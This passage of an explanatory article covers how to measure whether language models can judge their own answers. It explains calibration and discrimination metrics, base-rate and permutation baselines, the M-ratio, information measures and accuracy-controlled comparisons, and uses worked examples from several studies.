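# Controlling for capability when testing whether AI models can judge their own answers

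## What a test of self-assessment measures, and how capability affects the score

Self-assessment, in research on large language models, is a model's judgment of whether its own answer to a question is correct, or will be. The judgment can take the form of words ("I'm fairly sure") or of a probability. People and software increasingly act on what these models produce, often without checking it, so it makes a practical difference whether low confidence goes with the errors. Two models that are each right 90% of the time are very different tools if one attaches low confidence to most of its mistakes and the other doesn't. Developers rarely publish that difference. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, went through the public reports on nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found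 no figures on how well confidence matched correctness in any of them. (They offer the review as an illustration and allow that they may have missed isolated cases.)

Academic studies measure how well models judge their own answers, and models often score well. A good score is hard to interpret, though. A model that picks out its own errors might have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about its own correctness that an outside model of equal skill lacks, or it might just be good at the subject. A chemist marking anonymous exam scripts can tell right answers from wrong ones, and she would do it just as well if one of the scripts were her own. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Metacognition in LLMs* and note that general ability can still influence scores on its benchmarks. Below, "capability" means any skill that can raise a self-assessment score without self-knowledge.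 This includes skill at answering questions and skill at judging answers, which don't always go together.

### From a question to a confidence score

Researchers ask a model (the answering model) a question, grade its answer against a reference, and ask a judge how likely the answer is to be correct. In self-assessment, the answering model is also the judge. Each question yields a confidence between 0 and 1 and a grade of 1 or 0, and all the usual scores are calculated from those pairs.

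Most of this work began with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study by the AI company Anthropic of four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Several studies have since replicated and extended its findings, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026).

There are three common ways to get a model's confidence in its answer, and the simplest is to ask for a percentage. This works on any model that produces text, and it measures what a user would see, but van Duijn and colleagues report that models asked for a percentage are mostly overconfident.

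Kadavath and colleagues used a less direct method called P(True). They sampled an answer from the model, put it in a fresh prompt with the question, labeled it the "proposed answer", and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to (A). Nothing in the prompt marks the answer as the model's own, and the researchers note that language models typically have no explicit way to tell their own text from a third party's. So the P(True) question is about the world, namely whether an answer is correct, even though the model wrote that answer.

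The model estimates P(IK), short for "probability that I know", before it answers. For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers, graded them, and trained the model, with a small extra output layer, to predict the share that were right. If 20 of the 30 were right, the target was two thirds. Predicting this share comes closer to assessing the model itself, since different models know different things.

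Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can have good token probabilities and poor stated percentages, or the reverse. Comparing one model's P(True) with another's stated percentage therefore confuses differences between the models with differences between the methods.

### Calibration and discrimination on ten answers

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives 80% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. A model can easily have one without the other. Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right, so its base rate (the share of its answers that are correct) is 60%. Here are three invented sets of confidences for the same ten answers, with their scores.

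| Answer | Grade | Varied | Constant | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | right | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| 4 | right | 90% | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | wrong | 90% | 60% | 99% |
| 6 | right | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 7 | right | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| 8 | wrong | 50% | 60% | 99% |
| 9 | wrong | 50% | 60% | 99% |
| 10 | wrong | 50% | 60% | 99% |
| **ECE** (lower is better) | | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
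| **Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| **AUROC** (higher is better) | | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In the "varied" column, five answers have 90% confidence and four of them are right. The other five have 50% confidence and two are right. The gap is 0.10 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.10. The ECE depends on the bins, though, and would be 0.38 with one answer per bin.

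The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence $p_i$ and grade $y_i$:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

It reflects both calibration and discrimination. AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. In the "varied" column, 12 pairs are in the correct order, 2 are in the wrong order and 10 are tied, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71.

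In the "constant" column, the model states 60% confidence on every answer and is right 60% of the time, so its ECE is zero. But every pair of answers ties, so AUROC is at chance and the confidence is useless for finding the errors. The model does have its overall accuracy right, which is a fact about itself, but anyone could read that single number off a leaderboard.

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model is right half the time. An estimator that always outputs 0.5 gets an ECE of 0, and so does an oracle that outputs 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. An estimator that outputs 0.75 for every right answer and 0.25 for every wrong one gets a much worse ECE of 0.25, even though a cut-off at 0.5 would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

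The "inflated" column uses an example from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026), in which right answers get 100% confidence and wrong ones get 99%, so discrimination is perfect but calibration is terrible. Real models can tend toward this pattern. When Kadavath and colleagues asked for P(True) without tailored examples, their largest model separated right from wrong samples well, yet it gave almost every arithmetic answer a probability above 50%. Adding more worked examples to the prompt mainly improved calibration, with less effect on AUROC.

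### Three routes from capability to a high score

The obvious way to judge a proposed answer to a question is to work out the answer again and compare the two. A judge that can produce the right answer will do well at this whoever wrote the proposed one. P(True) is especially open to this strategy because its prompt includes the proposed answer.

Answering skill also improves the evidence on which a model can base its confidence. Servajean and Servajean make the point with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for two-way choices such as "is this sentence positive or negative?". Answering skill there is

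$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For the sentiment task, the hit rate could be the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The quantity $d'$ is the distance, in standard deviations, between the two kinds of input on the model's internal scale of evidence. If confidence draws on that same evidence, a small $d'$ puts a ceiling on discrimination. Psychologists correct for this with meta-$d'$, the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings actually observed. The M-ratio, meta-$d'$ divided by $d'$, equals 1 when confidence uses all the information that went into the answer.

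Researchers tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on judging sentiment, telling spoken from written sentences, and spotting a deleted "the", with 10,000 to 20,000 trials per estimate. AUROC and $d'$ had a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC was higher on tasks the model was better at, while the M-ratio did not differ significantly between tasks. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on sentiment than Mistral had on spoken versus written sentences, but a lower M-ratio.

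That's good evidence that raw AUROC partly reflects answering skill, but weaker evidence that the M-ratio removes all of that skill's influence. The method is designed for two-way choices and relies on assumptions about how the internal evidence is distributed. Servajean and Servajean also cite recent challenges to its independence from task skill. Even an M-ratio near 1 shows only that a model used its evidence efficiently. Another model with the same evidence might have produced the same ratings.

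A judge can also do well without knowing any answers, by recognising hard questions. One of the test sets in Kadavath and colleagues mixes sums like 4 plus 9 with problems like 622 × 363 − 596. Someone who had never seen the model's answers could predict most of its errors from the number of digits. When the researchers trained P(IK) on several tasks at once, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.987 on this arithmetic set and 0.873 on trivia questions, where difficulty is harder to judge from the question. This difference is consistent with P(IK) relying on visible difficulty.

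Some of the study's more striking examples have the same weakness. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer. The estimate clearly responds to available information, but including the answer makes the question easier for anyone. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the model could be learning how hard a question is in general.

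The remaining way to score well requires no insight into individual questions. If a model is right 95% of the time, a judge that approves everything is right 95% of the time too. The Brier score, where lower is better, has the same weakness. A constant confidence equal to the base rate $b$ scores $b(1-b)$, which is 0.24 at a base rate of 60%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. When a model is almost always wrong, a judge can score well by rejecting everything. Kadavath and colleagues found that their smaller models got nearly every programming problem and maths word problem wrong, and so achieved low Brier scores and good calibration curves by trivially predicting probabilities near zero. Constant-answer baselines and permutation tests are designed to detect this, and accuracy matching is meant to equalise its effect between models. AUROC doesn't reward constant answers, which always score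 0.5, but a judge can still raise its AUROC by solving the questions or estimating their difficulty.

### Judges against answering models

This suggests having models judge each other's answers as well as their own. The results form a grid, with judges in the rows and answering models in the columns. Each cell holds a score such as AUROC, and the cells on the diagonal hold the self-assessment scores.

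Kadavath and colleagues filled in such a grid for P(True) with their models of different sizes. Larger judges did better, and answers from smaller models were always easier to judge. So along the diagonal, where each model judges its own answers, larger models are better judges but have harder answers to judge. Self-assessment still improved with size, which is an encouraging result about judging skill but doesn't isolate self-knowledge. It also doesn't show which skill is responsible, because a larger judge presumably knows more answers and is also better at spotting hard questions.

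A model may be at a disadvantage when judging its own answers. Its wrong answers are, almost by definition, ones it found plausible, and Kadavath and colleagues suggest that this is why a model's own samples may be harder for it to classify than text from elsewhere. A model that judges its own answers only as well as an equally capable outside model does could therefore still have some self-knowledge, offset by the difficulty of recognizing its own errors.

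What would count as evidence is a diagonal that beats the level which the skill of the judges and the difficulty of the answers would predict. For two models A and B, write $s_{JM}$ for the score of judge $J$ on the answers of model $M$. The average home advantage is

$$h=\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(s_{AA}-s_{BA})+(s_{BB}-s_{AB})\bigr]$$

Each difference compares two judges on the same answers. If B is a better judge than A by a fixed margin, that margin puts A at a disadvantage when it judges its own answers in the first difference, and gives B an equal advantage when it judges its own in the second. The two effects cancel when the differences are combined.

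Kadavath and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with P(IK). They compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with identical architecture and roughly equal capability but different training data. On the trivia test set, A alone was right on 650 questions and B alone on 826. A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only A got right and 0.408 on those only B got right. B's averages were 0.409 and 0.477, respectively. If P(IK) reflected only difficulty shared by both models, they should have ranked the two groups the same way. Instead, each model's average was about 6 percentage points higher on the questions only it got right, so P(IK) contains some model-specific signal.

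Model-specific signal isn't necessarily privileged, however. Each P(IK) had been through training on its own model's grades, and an outsider with the same grades might learn the same strengths and weaknesses. The researchers therefore crossed the training as well, starting from each model and teaching it to predict the correctness of each. The AUROCs were:

| Judge starts from | Predicting A's correctness | Predicting B's correctness |
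|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Model B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

The home advantage $h$ is about 0.013, and almost all of it comes from the right-hand column. Both models may have a small home advantage, which is offset in A's column because B is also the slightly better judge, or there may be no general advantage and only an effect in B's column. With two models and no error bars, we can't tell which. Kadavath and colleagues call the result mixed but encouraging, which seems fair.

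This experiment held capability fixed by matching size and, approximately, accuracy. Other choices are possible, and they control for different things.

A judge from the same family as the answering model (one developer's line of models, such as the different sizes of Qwen2.5) shares much of its training data, so the two probably have many of the same facts and gaps. Skill can still vary a lot within a family. Using a same-family judge may also control for too much. If both models share the information that makes self-assessment work, a tie between them wouldn't rule out self-knowledge.

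Matching models on size is easy but fairly crude, because parameter count is only a proxy for skill, as the gap between 650 and 826 shows even for two models with the same architecture. Matching on accuracy equalises the base rate, so both models would score the same if they approved every answer. But two models with 60% accuracy can be right on different questions, and they may not be equally good at judging their answers.

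The strictest control is to compare two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong. This removes differences in which questions each model can answer, but it discards data. Even then, one model's wrong answers may be easier to catch than the other's, for example if it wrote nonsense where the other got one digit wrong.

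## Comparing self-assessment with chance

Comparing two judges is of little use unless at least one of them does better than a judge with no information. This baseline is hard to choose because an uninformed judge could give the same verdict every time, give the model's overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, or assign its confidences to answers at random, and each strategy gets a different score. Some results look impressive mainly because researchers compared them with the wrong baseline.

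### Always saying "yes"

Suppose model A gets 90 of 100 questions right and, when asked whether each answer is correct, always replies "yes". Its verdicts match the grades on 90 questions, so its self-assessment accuracy is 90%. Model B gets 60 right. It approves 54 of those and rejects 24 of its 40 wrong answers, so its self-assessment accuracy is 78%. A scores higher, even though it found none of its errors and B found more than half.

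Balanced accuracy fixes this by scoring right and wrong answers separately and averaging the two:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{right answers approved}}{\text{all right answers}}+\frac{\text{wrong answers rejected}}{\text{all wrong answers}}\right)$$

A's balanced accuracy is (90/90 + 0/10)/2, or 50%, and B's is (54/60 + 24/40)/2, or 75%. A judge that gives every answer the same verdict scores 50% whatever the base rate, and a coin flip scores 50% on average. The drawback of balanced accuracy is that it is noisy when a model makes few errors. A made only ten, so each one is worth 5 percentage points of its score, and the problem gets worse as models improve and make fewer errors.

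Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, use a score of the unbalanced kind. Their benchmark tests 18 models on 15 cognitive functions, one of which they call "knowledge boundary". The model answers 453 difficult questions, 198 from the graduate-level science test GPQA-Diamond and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam. In a separate conversation it sees each question again and replies "yes" or "no" to whether it can solve it. The score is

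$$s=\frac{\#(\text{right and "yes"})+\#(\text{wrong and "no"})}{\#(\text{all questions})}$$

This formula does not correct for the base rate. A model with accuracy $a$ scores $a$ by always replying "yes" and $1-a$ by always replying "no", and the higher of these is at least 50%. On questions this hard, always replying "no" may well score higher.

The benchmark lists a random baseline of 20.2% for the task, which is puzzling, because flipping a coin between "yes" and "no" gives 50% whatever the model's accuracy. A figure of 20.2% would fit a model that guesses its answers, gets about a fifth of them right, and then claims to know them all. One of the two constant replies, always "yes" or always "no", will score at least 50%, so scoring above 20.2% isn't evidence of self-knowledge. Li and colleagues also calculate a normalised gain, which is the models' average improvement over the random baseline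 divided by the largest possible improvement. But this calculation uses the same 20.2% for every model, so it can't remove differences between their base rates. The task might still measure something useful, but to find out we'd need each model's accuracy and its best constant-reply score alongside the reported one.

### Reporting the base rate

The equivalent strategy for a judge that gives probabilities is to state the base rate on every question, which gives a perfect ECE. AwarenessBench scores confidence as 1 − ECE, so this strategy would score 100%. The score depends on accuracy when a model always states the same confidence, although Li and colleagues describe it as entirely independent of whether the initial answers were correct. For example, a model that always states 90% scores 100% if it is right 90% of the time and 40% if it is right 30% of the time.

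A judge whose confidence varies can also be uninformative. Subramani and colleagues consider a "noisy" estimator for a model that is right half the time, which draws each confidence at random between 0.25 and 0.75. With narrow bins, its ECE is about 0.125, half that of their 0.75/0.25 estimator, which separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

Their alternative score, Euro, measures what the confidence is worth to someone deciding which answers to trust. Let $u$ be the relative value of rejecting a wrong answer. At $u=0.9$, rejecting a wrong answer is worth nine times as much as accepting a right one, so the user should accept only answers with confidence above 0.9. If the user accepts $TP$ of the $C$ right answers and rejects $TN$ of the $W$ wrong ones, then

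$$\text{Euro}(u)=\frac{(1-u)\,TP+u\,TN}{(1-u)\,C+u\,W}$$

A perfect judge scores 1 at every $u$. For a model that is right half the time, the constant base-rate estimator scores an average of 0.75 over $u$ from 0 to 1. This average is the floor, and it rises to 0.86 for a model that is right 90% of the time.

The floor is never below 0.75. When Subramani and colleagues used six models' raw probabilities for their own outputs as confidence, the average scores were below it, at 0.72 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, 0.66 on summarising scientific papers and 0.53 on calling software tools. A user who ignored those probabilities and knew only how often each model was right (by subject, for MMLU) would have made better decisions. The probabilities might still separate right answers from wrong ones, because poor calibration alone can put a judge's score below the floor. Estimators that the researchers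 trained on the models' internal activations exceeded the floor, with best scores of 0.83, 0.78 and 0.88 on the same three tasks.

### Shuffling confidence across answers

A permutation test keeps all of a model's grades and confidences but pairs them at random. This preserves the base rate, the average confidence and the number of "yes" replies, but removes any systematic link between confidence and correctness. Repeating the shuffle a few thousand times shows how high the score can get by chance.

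Model A's verdicts are all "yes", so shuffling them leaves its score at 90%, and its advantage over chance is zero. Model B approved 70 answers and rejected 30. If we shuffled those verdicts, we'd expect 70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.4 = 54 matches. B got 78, which is 24 points above its chance level.

Shuffling also corrects for small samples. Some measures of association, such as mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), average above zero even when answers and confidence levels are paired at random, because chance rarely spreads right answers evenly over the confidence levels. With eight confidence levels, a standard approximation puts this average at about 0.05 bits for 100 answers and about 0.001 bits for 5,000. Researchers can subtract the shuffled average from the measured value.

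With thousands of answers, however, even a very weak link between confidence and correctness will score higher than every shuffle. A tiny p-value therefore shows that some link exists, but the size of the score is needed to judge whether the link is strong enough to matter.

### Guessing again after a grader reveals the errors

In research on self-correction, a model reviews its answers and may change them. Several early studies found that this raised accuracy substantially. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced some of the gains to experimenters using the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. This meant the model never had to work out which of its answers were wrong, and never risked changing a right answer to a wrong one.

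On a five-option question, that help is worth a lot. Once a grader has ruled out one option, a random guess among the other four succeeds a quarter of the time. Starting from 75% accuracy, one random retry gives 75 + 25/4 = 81.25%. In general, accuracy after retry $k$ is

$$x_k=x_{k-1}+\frac{1-x_{k-1}}{5-k}$$

and by the fourth retry it reaches 100% with no knowledge at all. Huang and colleagues compared this baseline with real models on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions:

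| Accuracy on CommonsenseQA | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.8% | 82.0% |
| Two rounds of self-correction, errors revealed | 89.7% | 85.5% |
| Two rounds of random guessing, errors revealed | 87.9% | 91.0% |
| Two rounds of self-correction, errors not revealed | 41.8% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5 appeared to gain 14 points, but it beat guessing by less than 2. GPT-4 did worse than guessing, perhaps because, unlike the guesser, it could repeat an answer that the grader had already marked wrong.

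The gains disappeared once the models no longer had the grader's help. In the revised version of the paper, Huang and colleagues attribute the falling accuracy to models' basic inability to properly judge whether their reasoning is correct.

That inference can fail, as model B shows. Suppose its questions have five options and it replaces every answer it rejects with a random one of the other four. It fixes about 6 of the 24 errors it caught and loses the 6 right answers it wrongly rejected, so its accuracy stays at 60%. A model can therefore have a balanced accuracy of 75% and still gain nothing from self-correction. The outcome also depends on how readily the model changes its answers, which the wording of the prompt affects. Across three review prompts, Llama-2's accuracy fell from 64.0% to between 24.0% and 37.5% after one round. All these models date from 2023 and the figures may not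 carry over to current ones, but the guessing baseline applies to any experiment in which a grader picks the answers to revise.

### The M-ratio and its limits

Balanced accuracy and shuffling remove the advantage of a high base rate, but not the advantage of being good at the task. The M-ratio is meant to remove the second advantage by dividing meta-$d'$ by $d'$, the model's skill at answering. If a model has a $d'$ of 2 but its ratings look like those of an ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1.5, the ratio is 0.75, which means its confidence ratings reflect only some of the evidence behind its answers.

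The best argument for the M-ratio is that it can distinguish models in ways that skill, measured by $d'$, doesn't. In Servajean and Servajean's experiments, GPT-5's $d'$ for noticing a deleted "the" was more than twice DeepSeek's or Mistral's. Its M-ratio was also higher, but the researchers couldn't establish that the difference was large enough to matter. On judging sentiment, the three models had no detectable difference in $d'$, yet DeepSeek's M-ratio was 0.16 below GPT-5's and 0.20 below Mistral's. Unlike AUROC, the M-ratio also has a natural standard of comparison, since 1 is the ideal on any task. All nine combinations of model and task fell below 1.

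Unlike most questions people ask language models, these tasks are all two-way choices. Cacioli (2026) used the M-ratio for open-ended trivia questions in an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but then withdrew that analysis. A model naming the capital of a country doesn't have two kinds of question to tell apart, so $d'$ can't be calculated.

It's possible to force an M-ratio calculation by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of input and the confidence level as the response. But meta-$d'$ also comes from confidence and correctness, so the numerator and denominator summarise the same table and the ratio is near 1 by construction. The method assumes that confidence is equally spread out for right and wrong answers, so the remaining variation reflects any difference between the two spreads. In Cacioli's data, the M-ratios from this calculation had a rank correlation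 of 0.95 with the ratio of the two spreads.

The same objection applies to *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which reports M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2 on exam questions, school maths problems and common misconceptions. Its $d'$ and meta-$d'$ both compare how often confidence exceeds a cut-off on right and on wrong answers, but they use different cut-offs. Dividing each model's reported meta-$d'$ by its M-ratio gives a $d'$ of about 1.9 to 2.0 for all six models, even though their accuracy ranges from 68% to 81%. These values are approximate because the published figures are averages over three datasets. If $d'$ is nearly the same for every model, dividing by it does little to control for differences in capability.

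The main finding is better supported because it compares each model with itself. Every model scored higher on self-assessment when asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of the usual 0 to 100, while accuracy stayed about the same. On the 0 to 100 scale, the models came fairly close to the constant-answer strategy, with the three most common values making up between 78% and 92% of each model's replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those.

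### Metacognitive information in four models

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure that needs only confidence and correctness. It is the mutual information between the two, divided by the entropy of correctness:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r}=\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

Entropy here measures how uncertain we are about whether an answer is right. When a share $p$ of answers is right, the entropy is $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, which is 1 bit at 50% and 0 bits when all answers are right or all are wrong. The ratio is the fraction of that uncertainty that disappears once we know the model's confidence.

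Suppose a model gives 50 answers with high confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 with low confidence, of which 15 are right.

1. Overall, 60 of 100 answers are right, so the initial uncertainty is $H(0.6)=0.971$ bits.
2. Among high-confidence answers it is $H(0.9)=0.469$ bits, and among low-confidence ones it is $H(0.3)=0.881$ bits. The average is 0.675 bits.
3. Confidence has therefore removed 0.971 − 0.675 = 0.296 bits, and 0.296/0.971 is about 0.30.

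Model A, which always replies "yes", scores 0, and Model B scores 0.22. Stating the base rate every time also scores 0, so the measure needs no separate comparison with these constant answers.

The measure ignores the direction of the link between confidence and accuracy. If the low-confidence group had been the one with 45 correct answers, the result would still be 0.30. Cacioli therefore checked the direction and found that accuracy rose with confidence for every model on both datasets. On TriviaQA, for example, Gemma-2 got 31% right in the quarter of answers with the lowest confidence and 86% in the quarter with the highest.

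The study covers four small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of factual search queries. The models answered every question at seven temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, for a total of 224,000 trials. Data for three of the models came from *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026). The main comparisons use a single temperature, so each uses 5,000 or 3,000 answers per model.

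Confidence here is the average log-probability of the words in the answer, sorted into eight levels, not a rating the models gave themselves. Cacioli describes this average as a measure of fluency and does not claim that a high score means a model "knows that it knows".

Each estimate went through 2,000 shuffles, whose average the study subtracts. All four TriviaQA scores beat the permutation null, with p < 0.001. That was a low bar with 5,000 answers, but the scores themselves aren't tiny:

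| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Information, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 47.8% | 0.300 | 0.847 | 0.145 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 56.0% | 0.206 | 0.792 | 0.085 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 58.4% | 0.263 | 0.833 | 0.157 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 62.7% | 0.151 | 0.760 | 0.108 |

On TriviaQA, the most accurate model had the least informative confidence, about half as informative as that of the model with the most informative confidence. In this sample, the new measure ranks the models in the same order as AUROC on both datasets. According to the abstract, Gemma-2's confidence is reliably the least informative on both datasets, but the paper's table shows a lower value for Mistral on Natural Questions.

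The temperature results are better evidence that the measure doesn't just track accuracy. As temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, accuracy fell for all four models, but the information score changed by less than 0.03 for three of them. For the fourth, Llama-3-8B-Base, confidence became more informative as accuracy fell.

The information scores also ranked the four models in the same order as a practical test, in which a user keeps only the half of the answers with the highest confidence. This raised Llama-3-8B-Base's accuracy by 26 points and Gemma-2's by 17. This agreement is reassuring but not very surprising, since both measures use the same confidences and grades.

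### How a grading error produced a perfect correlation

The table above comes from version 3 of the paper, dated July 2026. Version 2 had a more striking result that was largely an artefact of the grading. It reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, with a rank correlation of −1.00 on TriviaQA.

An automated scorer marked an answer right only if it was identical or nearly identical to one on a list of accepted answers. It therefore often rejected a correct name inside a longer sentence, which penalised wordy models much more than terse ones. Checked against 1,200 human judgments, the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

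For version 3, Cacioli also accepted answers that contained a correct name anywhere in the text. Agreement with the human graders rose from 0.76 to 0.86. Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points, and its information score fell from 0.328, the highest of the four, to 0.206, the second lowest. The score's correlation with accuracy weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions.

The paper doesn't explain why the grading errors made Mistral's confidence look more informative, but a simple example shows how it could happen. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers with high confidence and 50 long answers with low confidence, and 30 in each group are right. Its confidence doesn't predict correctness. Now suppose the scorer marks half of the correct long answers as wrong. The model then appears to be right on 60% of its high-confidence answers and only 30% of its low-confidence ones,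 so its confidence seems to predict correctness when it actually predicts length.

A permutation test can't tell whether a link between confidence and grades comes from the model or from the grader, because shuffling destroys both kinds. The only remedy is to check the grades, ideally separately for each model. Human graders found that 18.4% of the answers the corrected scorer still rejects are right, and that share differs between models by a factor of 2.4, so small differences in the table above could easily change again.

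A chance baseline for the headline correlation would have helped. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect inverse ranking would occur by chance one time in 24. In version 2, the two least accurate models scored 42.7% and 42.8%, and swapping their ranks would have broken the perfect correlation.

### Question difficulty also beats chance

Even when every answer is graded correctly, a predictor with no information about the model can beat every baseline so far. In the worked example, 45 of 50 high-confidence answers and 15 of 50 low-confidence answers were right. If the two groups were easy and hard questions instead, a predictor that uses only the questions could produce the same table. Its information score would be 0.30, as high as the best of the four models on TriviaQA. Its AUROC and balanced accuracy would both be 0.81, and it would easily pass a permutation test.

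Chance baselines fail here because shuffling confidence across all questions breaks every link between confidence and correctness, including the link through difficulty. A stricter test would shuffle confidence only among questions of equal difficulty. A predictor that uses only difficulty gives those questions the same confidence, so it would no longer beat the shuffled baseline, while a model whose confidence also reflects its own particular gaps in knowledge would still beat it, by a smaller margin.

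Cacioli's breakdown by subject is a small step toward controlling for question difficulty. Within single TriviaQA subjects, information scores ranged from 0.079 for Gemma-2 on science and technology to 0.350 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on sports, so the models' confidence didn't depend only on which subjects they were bad at. But questions within a subject still vary a lot in difficulty. A proper test needs a difficulty estimate for each question that doesn't come from the model being tested, such as another model's prediction of whether the answer will be right.

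## Comparing the calibration of models with different accuracy

Large language models often get better calibration scores than small ones, and models that reason at length before answering often score better than those that don't. These models also tend to get more questions right. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of their calibration advantage is a side effect of this higher accuracy. It proposes ACE (Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation), a set of three procedures that equalise two models' accuracy before comparing their calibration.

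### Identical confidence, different scores

Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and is right on a share $a$ of them. All its answers fall in one bin, so its ECE is $|a-q|$. Each right answer adds $(1-q)^2$ to the Brier score and each wrong one adds $q^2$, so

$$\text{Brier}=a(1-q)^2+(1-a)q^2=q^2+a(1-2q)$$

Suppose two models always state 90% confidence. Model A is right 80% of the time and model B 60% of the time. A gets an ECE of 0.1 and a Brier score of 0.17, while B gets 0.3 and 0.33. A looks much better calibrated, although both models state the same confidence.

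Yang and colleagues show that this also happens when confidence varies. Suppose two models have the same spread of confidence on their right answers, with mean $\mu_1$, and the same spread on their wrong answers, with mean $\mu_0$. The Brier score is then a straight-line function of accuracy. If both models are overconfident in every bin, the more accurate one has an ECE that is lower by

$$(a_A-a_B)(1-\mu_1+\mu_0)$$

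With average confidence of 95% on right answers and 85% on wrong ones, a 20-point lead in accuracy lowers the ECE by 0.18.

Higher accuracy doesn't always lower a model's expected calibration error (ECE). If a model always states 50% confidence and is right 60% of the time, raising its accuracy to 80% increases its ECE from 0.1 to 0.3. But models that state their confidence as percentages are mostly overconfident, so higher accuracy usually lowers their ECE.

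Across 40 comparisons between real models, the correlation between the gap in accuracy and the gap in ECE was −0.67, with a 95% interval from −0.81 to −0.45. Models with larger leads in accuracy tended to have larger leads in calibration. That fits the argument, but we'd see the same correlation if more accurate models really were better at judging their answers, so we can't determine from the correlation alone how much of the advantage is mechanical.

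### Three ways to equalise accuracy

Suppose models A and B answered the same 100 questions. Both were right on 55, both were wrong on 15, only A was right on 25, and only B was right on 5.

The strictest control in ACE, which Yang and colleagues call "Instance-Aligned" calibration, keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. In the example, that leaves 70 questions, and each model is right on 55 of them, or 79%. Since both always state 90% confidence, both now have an ECE of 0.11. In the real comparisons, this control kept a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%. It also lets researchers look separately at the questions that both models got wrong, where the stronger model's overconfidence is easier to see.

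"Distribution-Aligned" calibration keeps every question but changes how much each answer counts. To bring A down to B's accuracy, it gives A's answers the weights

$$w_{\text{right}}=\frac{a_B}{a_A}=\frac{0.6}{0.8}=0.75,\qquad w_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{1-a_B}{1-a_A}=\frac{0.4}{0.2}=2$$

A's 80 right answers now count as 60 and its 20 wrong answers as 40. Its ECE rises to 0.3 and its Brier score to 0.33, matching B's. The weighting adds some noise, because each of A's few errors now counts double. In this example, the weighted sample is about as precise as 80 unweighted answers. In the study, the median loss of precision was equivalent to losing about 10% of the sample, but the worst was equivalent to losing 86%.

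The remaining control, "Candidate-Aligned" calibration, has each model give a confidence for both A's answer and B's answer to every question. Both models therefore rate the same 200 answers, of which 140 are right, so the base rate is 70% for both.

Sharing the pool changes the task, however, because half of the answers a model rates now come from another model. A judge that can solve the question has an advantage in rating those answers, as it does with P(True). The shared pool equalises the base rate but not judging skill, and it lets any preference a model has for its own answers affect the ratings. Yang and colleagues treat this control as a diagnostic, not as a substitute for measuring how well models judge their own answers.

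### How often the rankings reversed

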